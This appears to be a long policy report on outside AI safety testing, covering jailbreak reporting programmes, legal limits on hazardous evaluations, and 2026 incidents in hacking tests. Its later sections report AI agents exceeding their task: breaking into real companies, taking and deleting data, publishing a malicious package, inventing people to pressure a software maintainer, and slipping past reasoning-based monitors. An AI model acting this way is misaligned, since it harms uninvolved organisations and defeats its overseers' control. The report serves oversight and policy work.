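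Google's terms permit jailbreaking only within its testing programmes, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that its public programme for reporting vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks. A tester without some other invitation from Google therefore has no approved way to look for them. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, so it does not think disclosure programmes are the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

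Non-disclosure agreements are reasonable until the developer fixes a dangerous flaw, but much harder to justify afterwards. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme to pay outsiders for finding bugs, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Testers could also inform governments and other affected developers.

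Anthropic's two programmes suggest that a company can accept looser terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the cyber programme's openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic announced it as the US government was lifting restrictions on Fable 5. Cyberattack jailbreaks may also be easier to discuss in public than instructions for a pathogen, so the difference between the two programmes does not necessarily reflect cynicism.

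### How access programmes select critics

A developer that invites testers can influence the criticism it receives by choosing who tests, without rejecting any findings. OpenAI, for example, vets the members of its network of outside red-teamers, and CyberScoop reports that it may call on some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. The developer can also judge the results. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company awards money at its sole discretion, using an internal grading scheme.

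Company staff can favour some applicants without intending to. With a hundred applications and little time, they will naturally pick people they know or people who were easy to work with last year. Applicants notice this, and may soften a report if they hope for another invitation. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped in getting access, and say that some applicants never heard back. Impressions among people who wanted access are weak evidence of favouritism, but developers could test them by publishing how many people apply, whom they accept and why they reject others.

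Letting an outside body choose which researchers get access would help more. The University of Michigan has served as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data, and Longpre and colleagues suggested that the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing power with researchers, could help build a similar network for AI. Developers could still undermine this by accepting only a few friendly universities as partners. Uninvited testing is the best check on that, which is a good reason for access programmes to supplement a safe harbor rather than replace it.

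### Whether a safe harbor shelters misuse

Developers have reason to worry about who is behind an account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that chatbots will help them with weapons and attack plans. If developers promised to leave researchers alone, such people could claim to be doing research.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on a later review of the person's conduct. Anyone who sells a jailbreak, uses the dangerous output or never reports the flaw breaks the conditions and gets no protection. This reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a court would have evidence of what the person did, and the threat of a breach-of-contract claim was never likely to deter a terrorist.

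The argument is much less convincing for account suspensions. A suspension can stop harm in progress, and a researcher and a terrorist may type the same words. If the developer waits to find out which one it is dealing with, a terrorist may already have the answer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, so they suggest reviewing researchers in advance or hearing appeals afterwards.

Appeals could also overwhelm an independent panel. If the owners of 1% of the accounts that Anthropic banned in late 2025 had appealed on the grounds that they were doing research, the panel would have faced about 14,500 cases in six months, or nearly 80 a day. It would have had to read them all, even though most would have been easy to dismiss.

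Developers should therefore give the legal promise to everyone who meets the conditions, since doing so is a small burden. For accounts, they could require researchers to register before running tests on weapons and handle everything else through appeals. Registration would be harder for a talented amateur with no university to vouch for them, so a nonprofit would need to register individuals too.

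### Reporting a flaw that several models share

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Reporting it only to the first company leaves the others exposed, while publishing it also alerts attackers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a plan by 34 authors to address this. The plan's definition of flaws includes bad mental-health advice as well as security holes.

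The researcher would first fill in a standard report that identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy that the behaviour violates, and includes tags to help the developer set priorities. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the report should also state how often the bad answer appears, which a screenshot can't show. A prompt that produces bomb-making instructions nine times in ten needs attention sooner than one that does so once in a thousand attempts.

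The report would go to a new body, a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone able to help. These could include the model's developer, the suppliers of its training data, websites that host copies of the model, companies that build apps on it, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and consider requests to extend it.

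A shared date matters when companies work at different speeds. Suppose a jailbreak affects four models and one developer fixes it within a week. If the researcher then publishes, attackers can use the method on the other three. Under the plan, the centre could ask the researcher to wait until all four developers have had a fair chance to fix the flaw. This works less well for models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can repair those copies remotely.

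Part of this system now exists. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a free online tool for reporting AI flaws that they developed with 49 experts (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). They had compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that each collected different information under different rules, so reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. With FLARE-AI, users answer six required questions and up to 30 in all, and the tool prepares one report for all affected developers, coordinators and databases. At launch it was a demonstration and could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

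Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would forward jailbreak reports, grade each jailbreak, pay the finder from a fund supplied by developers, and publish how long each company took to fix its models. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. The idea is good, but the clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that any intelligence service would want to steal, and it would depend on money from the companies it evaluated.

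Developers may also ignore a report to avoid creating written proof that they knew about a danger, which could help an injured person sue them for negligence. A law could remove this temptation by requiring developers to acknowledge serious reports within a few days.

Anyone coordinating reports also needs an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. The lack of one caused problems in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding,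 but others can check the claim by running those models.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily someone could discover the method. It is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Outside testers should have a say too, because companies that receive flaw reports are likely to rate too many flaws as minor if they write the scale alone.

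Some findings should not be reported through any of these channels. FLARE-AI screens at the start for reports involving sexual images of children. It sends people with such reports to the authorities instead of accepting the material, because even possessing it can be a crime.

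## Subjects that testers may not freely handle

A tester who has the developer's permission and an ethics committee's approval can still break the law, because the law restricts some material regardless of who holds it or why. In the United States, this affects tests involving biological and nuclear weapons, and both American and British law ban sexual images of children. Evaluators also restrict much material themselves, because federal policy on dual-use research barely covers what chatbots write.

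### When showing a colleague an answer is an export

The US government controls the export of information as well as goods. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of rules that can apply to a test of an AI model. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including unpublished know-how for producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, including biological agents modified for military use.

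Under both sets of rules, sharing controlled information with a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same office in San Francisco. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals under these rules. The rule affects AI evaluation because few people specialize in biological weapons, and many of the best are Canadian, British or from the European Union.

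Most biology is unaffected, because both sets of rules exclude information generally available to the public. A company's confidential test results usually don't qualify for that exclusion. A model trained entirely on public text may also combine facts into something nobody has published, which is what a good test is designed to find.

Suppose a nonprofit in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model. The team leader is American, the virologist is Canadian and the data analyst is Brazilian. The model gives the leader a detailed answer about producing a controlled toxin, and the leader wants to know whether the answer is correct.

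Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The US Commerce Department requires no licence to share certain biological technology with members, so the leader can probably show the answer to the Canadian virologist. Brazil is not a member, so the Brazilian analyst may have to wait for a licence, which can take a month or more, even though the analyst only needs to enter the answer in a spreadsheet.

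On Tuesday the model answers a question about an agent modified for use as a weapon. The State Department's rules may now apply, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents. The virologist can't see this answer without the department's authorisation, which can also take a month. The leader must judge the answer alone, even though the nonprofit hired the virologist to judge such answers.

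The Commerce Department's rules also forbid Americans, anywhere in the world, to provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that eliciting information from a model should not count as such a service. They are surely right, but the department had not confirmed this when they wrote in December 2025. Wilful violations of either set of rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

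The team could wait for licences, risk proceeding without them or leave its foreign staff out. Outside evaluators may get only a few days with a model before its release, so waiting is rarely realistic. A well-organised evaluator would apply long before any test, because both departments can issue authorisations that last several years and cover named people and specified information. That works for permanent staff but not for a specialist consulted at short notice.

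It is hard to tell how often this happens. Bloomfield and colleagues cite no case of the rules stopping an evaluation or the government prosecuting an evaluator, but a team that quietly keeps its Canadian colleague out of a meeting would leave no public record. Their best evidence of a practical problem is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI would gain from lighter regulation generally, but its complaint is consistent with the text of the rules.

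### Proposed changes to the export rules

Bloomfield and colleagues want the two departments to begin by issuing guidance that would confirm that genuine evaluations do not breach the ban on assisting weapons development, explain which licences to use and guarantee a quick answer to applications. They also propose narrow exceptions that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists from low-risk countries without a licence for each disclosure. In return, the organisations would screen staff, keep records for the government and accept periodic audits.

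OpenAI asked for a broader, general authorisation for AI companies to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That wording might not cover outside evaluators such as nonprofits. Neither department had issued guidance on AI evaluations by December 2025, and it is unclear whether either has responded since.

A developer could be responsible for an export if its public chatbot gives controlled information to foreign users, which is a good reason to test before release. Exempting AI from these rules entirely would remove that incentive, while an exception limited to evaluation would preserve it. The narrower exception would probably favour larger organisations, though, because a nonprofit with three employees would struggle to run a screening programme and prepare for audits.

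### Secret nuclear information

Export rules mostly leave an American free to study a model's answer alone, but nuclear secrecy law can prevent even that. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. The government interprets this to mean that the information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from physics textbooks. In 1979 a federal court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled whether this doctrine is constitutional.

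This makes it almost impossible for an ordinary evaluator to test thoroughly what a model knows about nuclear weapons. An evaluator without a security clearance has no reliable answers to check the model's against, and an official with a clearance is not allowed to supply them or even confirm that the model got something right. If the model did produce a working weapon design, the evaluator's computer might hold a secret that the evaluator had no authority to possess and could not recognise.

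Developers have therefore turned to the government. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, which tested Claude in a classified setting. NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that staff without security clearances could see, and together they built a filter to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the filter caught about 95% of weapons-related questions in a trial on artificial conversations, with no false alarms. Anthropic has not published how Claude itself performed, and it has said that NNSA shares only high-level measurements and guidance, so even the developer sees little of the evidence about its own model.

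An outside evaluator can still check whether a model refuses requests that are plainly about building a weapon, stopping as soon as the model starts to comply. The evaluator can also test the model on unclassified physics and engineering, and ask whether the developer sought government testing before release and what it changed afterwards, though the answer may depend on documents that the government won't make available. Hiring people with clearances is of limited help, because they still need official permission to use secret information for a particular project.

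The government therefore decides who tests and what the public learns. This is hard to avoid when tests involve bomb designs, but the government is also a large customer of AI companies and may have its own reasons to describe a model as safe. Inspectors from another part of government, or legislative staff with security clearances, could check the testers without releasing secrets.

### Images that are illegal to make

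Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children may itself be a crime. British law bans making or possessing such images, including computer-generated ones. The natural test is to ask the model for one, but if it complies, the evaluator has made an illegal image, which is both the best proof that the model is unsafe and evidence against the evaluator.

Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for images made during a test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) describes the same difficulty. It was published by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to have them removed. Text can be a problem too, since possessing written advice on abusing children is itself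 an offence.

Most companies have instead relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A tester might check whether an image model will make sexual pictures of consenting adults, which is legal, and infer how it would treat requests for sexual pictures of children, which the tester avoids typing. The inference is weak in both directions, because a model may allow adult pornography but reliably block sexual images of children, or appear strict about both but fail when someone rewords the request.

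### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has chosen to let a few organisations test directly. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a government minister create a legal defence for people the minister has authorised to test technology. The defence covers tests of whether a tool was built or adapted to make prohibited material, and whether an ordinary tool could be used to make it. It can apply to about a dozen offences in England and Wales, with similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. These offences include ones involving abuse images, extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults.

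This power came into force on June 29, 2026, two months after the Act passed. The defence has not yet taken effect, because it needs regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve, and none appear to have been made. Until they are, the scheme gives no added protection to a British evaluator who runs the direct test.

The Act names no testers. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* lists AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely candidates, and UK AISI expects "a small number of organisations". The Act does not exclude a university or a nonprofit evaluator, but neither can be sure of being chosen.

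The conditions of authorisation are also not yet settled. Regulations may let the minister set and change conditions, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. They may also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. UK AISI and the Home Office are to consult industry, police, academics and child-safety groups on safeguards that would stop images leaking, limit what testers do and protect testers' wellbeing. The wellbeing safeguards are welcome, since red-teamers usually have little protection.

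The list of offences has at least one notable gap. It omits making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images, which has been a crime in Britain since June 2026. An evaluator who altered a model to test how easily it could create such images might therefore need another defence, such as showing that the work was done to prevent crime. The minister can add offences to the list, again with Parliament's approval.

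Another new offence, possessing an AI model adapted to make abuse images, carries up to five years in prison but was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the testing defence could let approved organisations hold such models to study what they can do. Studying them matters because offenders often adapt freely available models after release, and UK AISI acknowledges that tests of the original model cannot fully prevent that.

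Parliament will vote on the rules but not on which testers are authorised. The UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes choosing testers and setting their conditions as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and argues that ministers must be able to act promptly as technology changes. The government also defended running one scheme for the whole United Kingdom, telling a Scottish committee that separate powers could lead to different criteria and safeguards. The committee replied in the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) that governments could also achieve consistency by coordinating separate laws.

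Speed is a fair reason for leaving names out of the Act, but the minister's choice of testers should still be open to scrutiny afterwards. Section 111 does not require the minister to publish the list of testers or explain a refusal. The regulations should require both, unless naming a tester would endanger its staff. They should also ensure that some authorised testers are independent of AI companies, because if most testers were developers, each company would be checking its own model.

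The scheme also permits testing without requiring it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, wants testing to be compulsory, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing*. That would be reasonable for companies that release powerful image models, but only once the scheme has enough authorised testers.

### The position in the United States

The United States appears to have no comparable scheme. Federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a real photograph of a child or if it shows an identifiable child. A separate obscenity law can cover drawings. Neither law has a general exception for AI safety testing.

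Someone charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. That may help a person who comes across an image by accident, but it fits systematic testing badly because the tester asked for the images and an unsafe model could produce three or more in under a minute. The Justice Department's promise not to charge good-faith security researchers doesn't help either, because it concerns the federal anti-hacking law.

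American evaluators therefore have to test indirectly or avoid the subject. Congress has a precedent if it wants to change this. It already protects the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit, from legal liability for handling the abuse images that companies report to it. A similar protection for a few named testers would be a modest step, and much safer than a general defence for anyone who claims to be doing research.

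### How evaluators restrict their own work

For much hazardous material, especially in biology, no law governs what American evaluators may publish, and they have developed their own practices. SecureBio and its partners keep the full set of questions in their Virology Capabilities Test private, sharing it only with developers and selected researchers. WMDP, a well-known public test, covers knowledge only indirectly related to weapons, and experts removed sensitive questions before its release. Anyone can rerun WMDP, but it measures the danger less directly.

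A test can also avoid creating anything new. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) describes how the developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, compared a version trained without data on worrying viruses with one trained with it. They scored both versions on how well they predicted the results of existing laboratory experiments, so nobody had to design a dangerous protein. Leaving out the data made the model worse at predictions about viral proteins without unduly harming its other work. The centre warns, however, that a test of how useful a model is for vaccine research can also show how useful it would be to an attacker. It recommends building secure computer systems alongside such tests.

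Vetted access is a compromise between publishing data and hiding it. A 2025 paper in *Science* showed that AI-designed proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and helped to fix the problem. The researchers published their main findings but gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva. People who want the material must tell IBBIS who they are and what they plan to do with it. Other scientists can therefore check the work, provided that IBBIS approves sceptics of the work as readily as its supporters.

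Written reports need a similar compromise. A redacted report might state how many tasks the model attempted, how often it succeeded and how experts did on the same tasks, but omit the questions and answers. Sharma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for biology papers, with open summaries and controlled access to high-risk methods. But a summary may still be unsafe, since their search flagged many papers from titles and abstracts alone. They also point out that researchers can avoid a journal's checks by posting a paper on a preprint server with looser rules. Similarly, an evaluator who withholds a method achieves little if another team soon publishes it.

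### What secrecy costs

Keeping test questions private has a scientific benefit, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. But it also hides mistakes. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse examined Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used public test, and estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers arrived at a lower figure of about 18%. FutureHouse could do this only because the questions were public. Outsiders can't tell whether a private virology test has fewer errors or more.

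Secrecy can also protect an evaluator or developer from embarrassment, because they can label a result "hazardous" to avoid revealing that a safeguard failed badly. Evaluators could reduce this problem by giving the complete report to a second evaluator, whom the developer didn't choose, with the right to say publicly whether the redactions were justified. Another organisation would then have to keep the report secure, and in biology sharing it might require an export licence, but this is much safer than publishing the full report and much better than just trusting the first evaluator and the developer.

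The table compares the four kinds of control. Nuclear testing combines a broad prohibition with a small number of officially approved testers.

| Form of control | Example | Who decides | Main cost to outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | US law on sexual images of children | Legislators | Nobody outside government can safely run the direct test |
| Licence | US export rules for biological information | The Commerce or State Department | Tests end before licences arrive, and foreign experts miss them |
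| Named authorised testers | The planned UK scheme for abuse images | A government minister | The minister can leave out awkward critics |
| Voluntary restraint | Private biology questions and redacted reports | The evaluator | Readers cannot tell caution from concealment |

The best approach to child abuse images is to ban them for everyone except a few authorised testers. Each image can harm a real child whose face it uses, and no scientific debate requires circulating such images widely. Biology needs lighter rules, because the same fact may help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, and reviewers often disagree about how much it would help either. A standing licence for qualified teams, including their foreign members, would control access to the most dangerous details without delaying every test.

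Voluntary restraint will have to cover most of what remains, since a government cannot reasonably license every sensitive question someone asks a chatbot. Such restraint only limits conscientious evaluators. Funders and journals could help by asking evaluators to say what they withheld, why, and who else has seen it.

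## Keeping tests from harming real systems

During 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computers while taking hacking tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The models reached those computers through an internet connection left open by accident. No ethics or biosafety committee had a reason to review such tests, so bystanders' safety depended on whether the evaluator and the developer had set up the network correctly and checked each other's work.

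### What a contained test needs

Irregular's tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises. In these exercises, the evaluator builds a small network of practice computers, hides a piece of data (the flag) on one of them, and tells an AI agent to break in and find it. The developer usually switches off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, so that the evaluator can measure what the model can do without them.

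Because an agent in this position has orders to attack and the tools to do it, it needs to run in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no route to anyone else's systems. Good isolation also separates test runs from each other, since agents can leave behind accounts and instructions for later agents to use, as happened in a British test that summer.

Most sandboxes need an outside connection, because the strongest models run on their developers' servers and the agent has to exchange messages with them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators allow only the connection to the model by default and verify the settings before every evaluation. It also recommends having the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real runs begin.

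A person or program also has to monitor each run as it happens. The Claude runs that went wrong at Irregular each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to detect the problem. It should watch network traffic as well as what the model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the worst of its incidents because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An alarm triggered by any connection to an outside address is not affected by the model's reasoning.

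The evaluator must be able to end a run at any hour, and the agent needs a way to give up. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge has a solution, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. Both sides need records good enough to reconstruct a run months later.

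The table divides these duties according to what each side controls. It is a sensible division of labour, not a legal one.

| Safeguard | Evaluator, which supplies the environment | Developer, which supplies the model |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Builds the sandbox and tests it before each evaluation | Asks for proof before providing a model without its usual filters |
| Outgoing connections | Blocks everything except the link to the model | Agrees in advance to any internet access |
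| Live monitoring | Watches the agent's actions and the network traffic | Watches the requests that reach its own servers |
| Stopping | Ends the run and disconnects the machines | Cuts off the model |
| Records | Keeps network logs and the settings for each run | Keeps transcripts of what the model wrote and did |

Sharing duties like this has a drawback, which is that each side may assume the other has done the checking.

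### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular, founded in Israel in 2023 as Pattern Labs, has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Nobody there or at its clients noticed the open connection until after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, 2026, that its models had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its records two days later.

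Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. All six took place in Irregular's environments. Anthropic's instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have caught this by checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the runs or reading the logs more thoroughly.

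Four of the six runs harmed the same organisation. Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company, so it attacked the real one, took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic said in September, but not in July, that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

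In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to access the company's database. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

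Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on July 23, the day it began the search. On July 27 it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models were affected too. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials for it. That sounds a lot like the Opus 4.7 incident, though neither company named the site. Meta learned of its case from Irregular. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models exploited a weakness in another company's service and that Meta has not publicly identified the model.

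Google confirmed only in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' breaches were part of one issue, which it had told the developers about in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Each developer chose when to tell the public. OpenAI had mentioned related incidents at other developers as early as August 4, but the four names were not all public until seven weeks after Anthropic's first announcement.

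### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic's July search used AI agents to pick out the relevant records, but the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to review the incidents. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. If Irregular is right that all the cases had one cause, the flaw had existed for about six months before anyone found it.

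Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, although Anthropic's own model did most of the reviewing. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it eight weeks, which the two can extend, along with access to transcripts and permission for staff to share confidential information.

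The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's view of the cause. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. By September the company thought that Claude had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

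Constantin argues that a single misconfigured environment shows a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four developers losing control of four models would show something about what AI can do. Constantin is right about how the agents got online. But an open connection does no damage by itself, and Anthropic's later findings suggest that the models' behaviour was also a substantial cause.

### Irregular's August account

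Irregular's own explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on August 14, traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and said that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". The company said it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement and would write a white paper on running such tests securely. The Blaze reported that Irregular had also added safeguards and expanded its manual review of what models do, but conceded that people alone cannot read all the activity these tests generate.

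The account does not give the number of break-ins. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Irregular instead used terms such as "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the site there was "a lot of marketing spin in there". A week earlier, before Google came forward, Irregular had refused to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

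Irregular's description is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. The two companies may use "scenario" differently. One configuration error could explain every case, but knowing the cause does not establish how many organisations were attacked.

The only figure Irregular gave was a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. This is plausible, since Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, though that total may include tests that Irregular did not build. A low rate is not very reassuring when companies run hundreds of thousands of these tests.

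In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports him saying that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended and that the fix was very simple, "solved during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day someone discovered the problem, because the break-ins had happened weeks or months earlier. Lahav had still disclosed few technical details. Other evaluators would benefit from knowing which setting was wrong and why no check revealed it. Irregular could publish that without helping an attacker, since it has closed the connection.

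### The UK institute's deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident in late July 2026. It is a government body, not an outside evaluator, but it runs similar tests. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, points out that an agent acting outside its task is a different problem from an agent escaping its sandbox, which did not happen here.

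UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives the numbers that Irregular's account lacks. The institute tested seven models over 122 runs on two practice networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. Agents also messaged real people to try to get them to run harmful code. UK AISI found no resulting damage, but it admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

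The activity began on July 25, and the institute noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff responded quickly, ending every run and isolating the machines within about an hour. But nobody had been watching the evaluation itself, and the agents had up to three days to act.

UK AISI named several causes besides open internet access. An error in some of the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although it also misbehaved in some runs without that error. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed some systems as off limits. However, the instructions did not tell agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, UK AISI's technical report lists this omission among five possible factors. UK AISI also accepted that it had judged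 the risk of open access tolerable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

It paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated October 1, reports that it had made all three, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre:

- tighter controls on which parts of the internet agents can reach
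- monitoring of evaluations as they run
- a reassessment of how it designs its tests and their environments.

Most testing resumed that week, about two months after the incident.

### Whether the government evaluator faced a stricter standard

UK AISI disclosed more than Irregular did. Within a week of the alarm, it published the number of runs, the number of unsanctioned actions, the models responsible and its own mistakes. It also worked with the software platform GitHub to notify the users the agents had approached.

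However, the stricter standard seems to have been largely self-imposed. UK AISI describes the pause, and the conditions for ending it, as its own commitments. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, defended the institute, telling The Indian Express that it "caught it and stopped it quickly". That description fits the hour after the alarm, but it is generous given the three days that passed before the alarm. The institute also said it intended to have METR review the incident, though in August the two were still deciding what the review would cover.

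Irregular's position was different because it had clients. It timed its August report to follow public comments by the developers involved, out of respect for their own processes. A firm that depends on four or five large customers has good commercial reasons to let them speak first, while a public body answers to ministers and Parliament. Taxpayers can reasonably expect more openness from a government evaluator, but the victims of a break-in need the same information whoever caused it. Developers' contracts could require evaluators to publish the number of affected runs and organisations within, say, 30 days of confirming an incident.

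UK AISI arguably had more to explain than Irregular, because it chose to connect its agents to the internet, whereas Irregular did so by mistake. But UK AISI's agents did no known damage, while models belonging to Irregular's clients took data from real companies.

### Who could be liable to the organisations affected

Contract law probably gives little help to a company hacked during a test. The company had no agreement with the evaluator or the developer, so it usually can't enforce their contract with each other. That contract may still determine which of the two ultimately pays, or whether the evaluator must carry insurance.

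Online platforms may be in a stronger legal position because they set terms for their users. Agents opened accounts on services such as GitHub and PyPI, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in the British test broke its terms. But a court would first have to decide whether those terms bind an organisation whose agent opened an account without instructions.

Negligence is the more natural claim for a company whose data an agent took or deleted. The company would have to show that the evaluator or developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Anthropic's statement that basic checks could have prevented the incidents would help show a lack of reasonable precautions. Proving such a loss may be harder, because courts in the United States and Britain often limit claims for purely financial losses between strangers.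 A defendant could also point out that Claude got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login.

The well-publicised disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic will make it harder for future defendants, such as an evaluator that leaves a connection open in 2027, to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an accident. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the disclosures "establish that the risk is no longer hypothetical".

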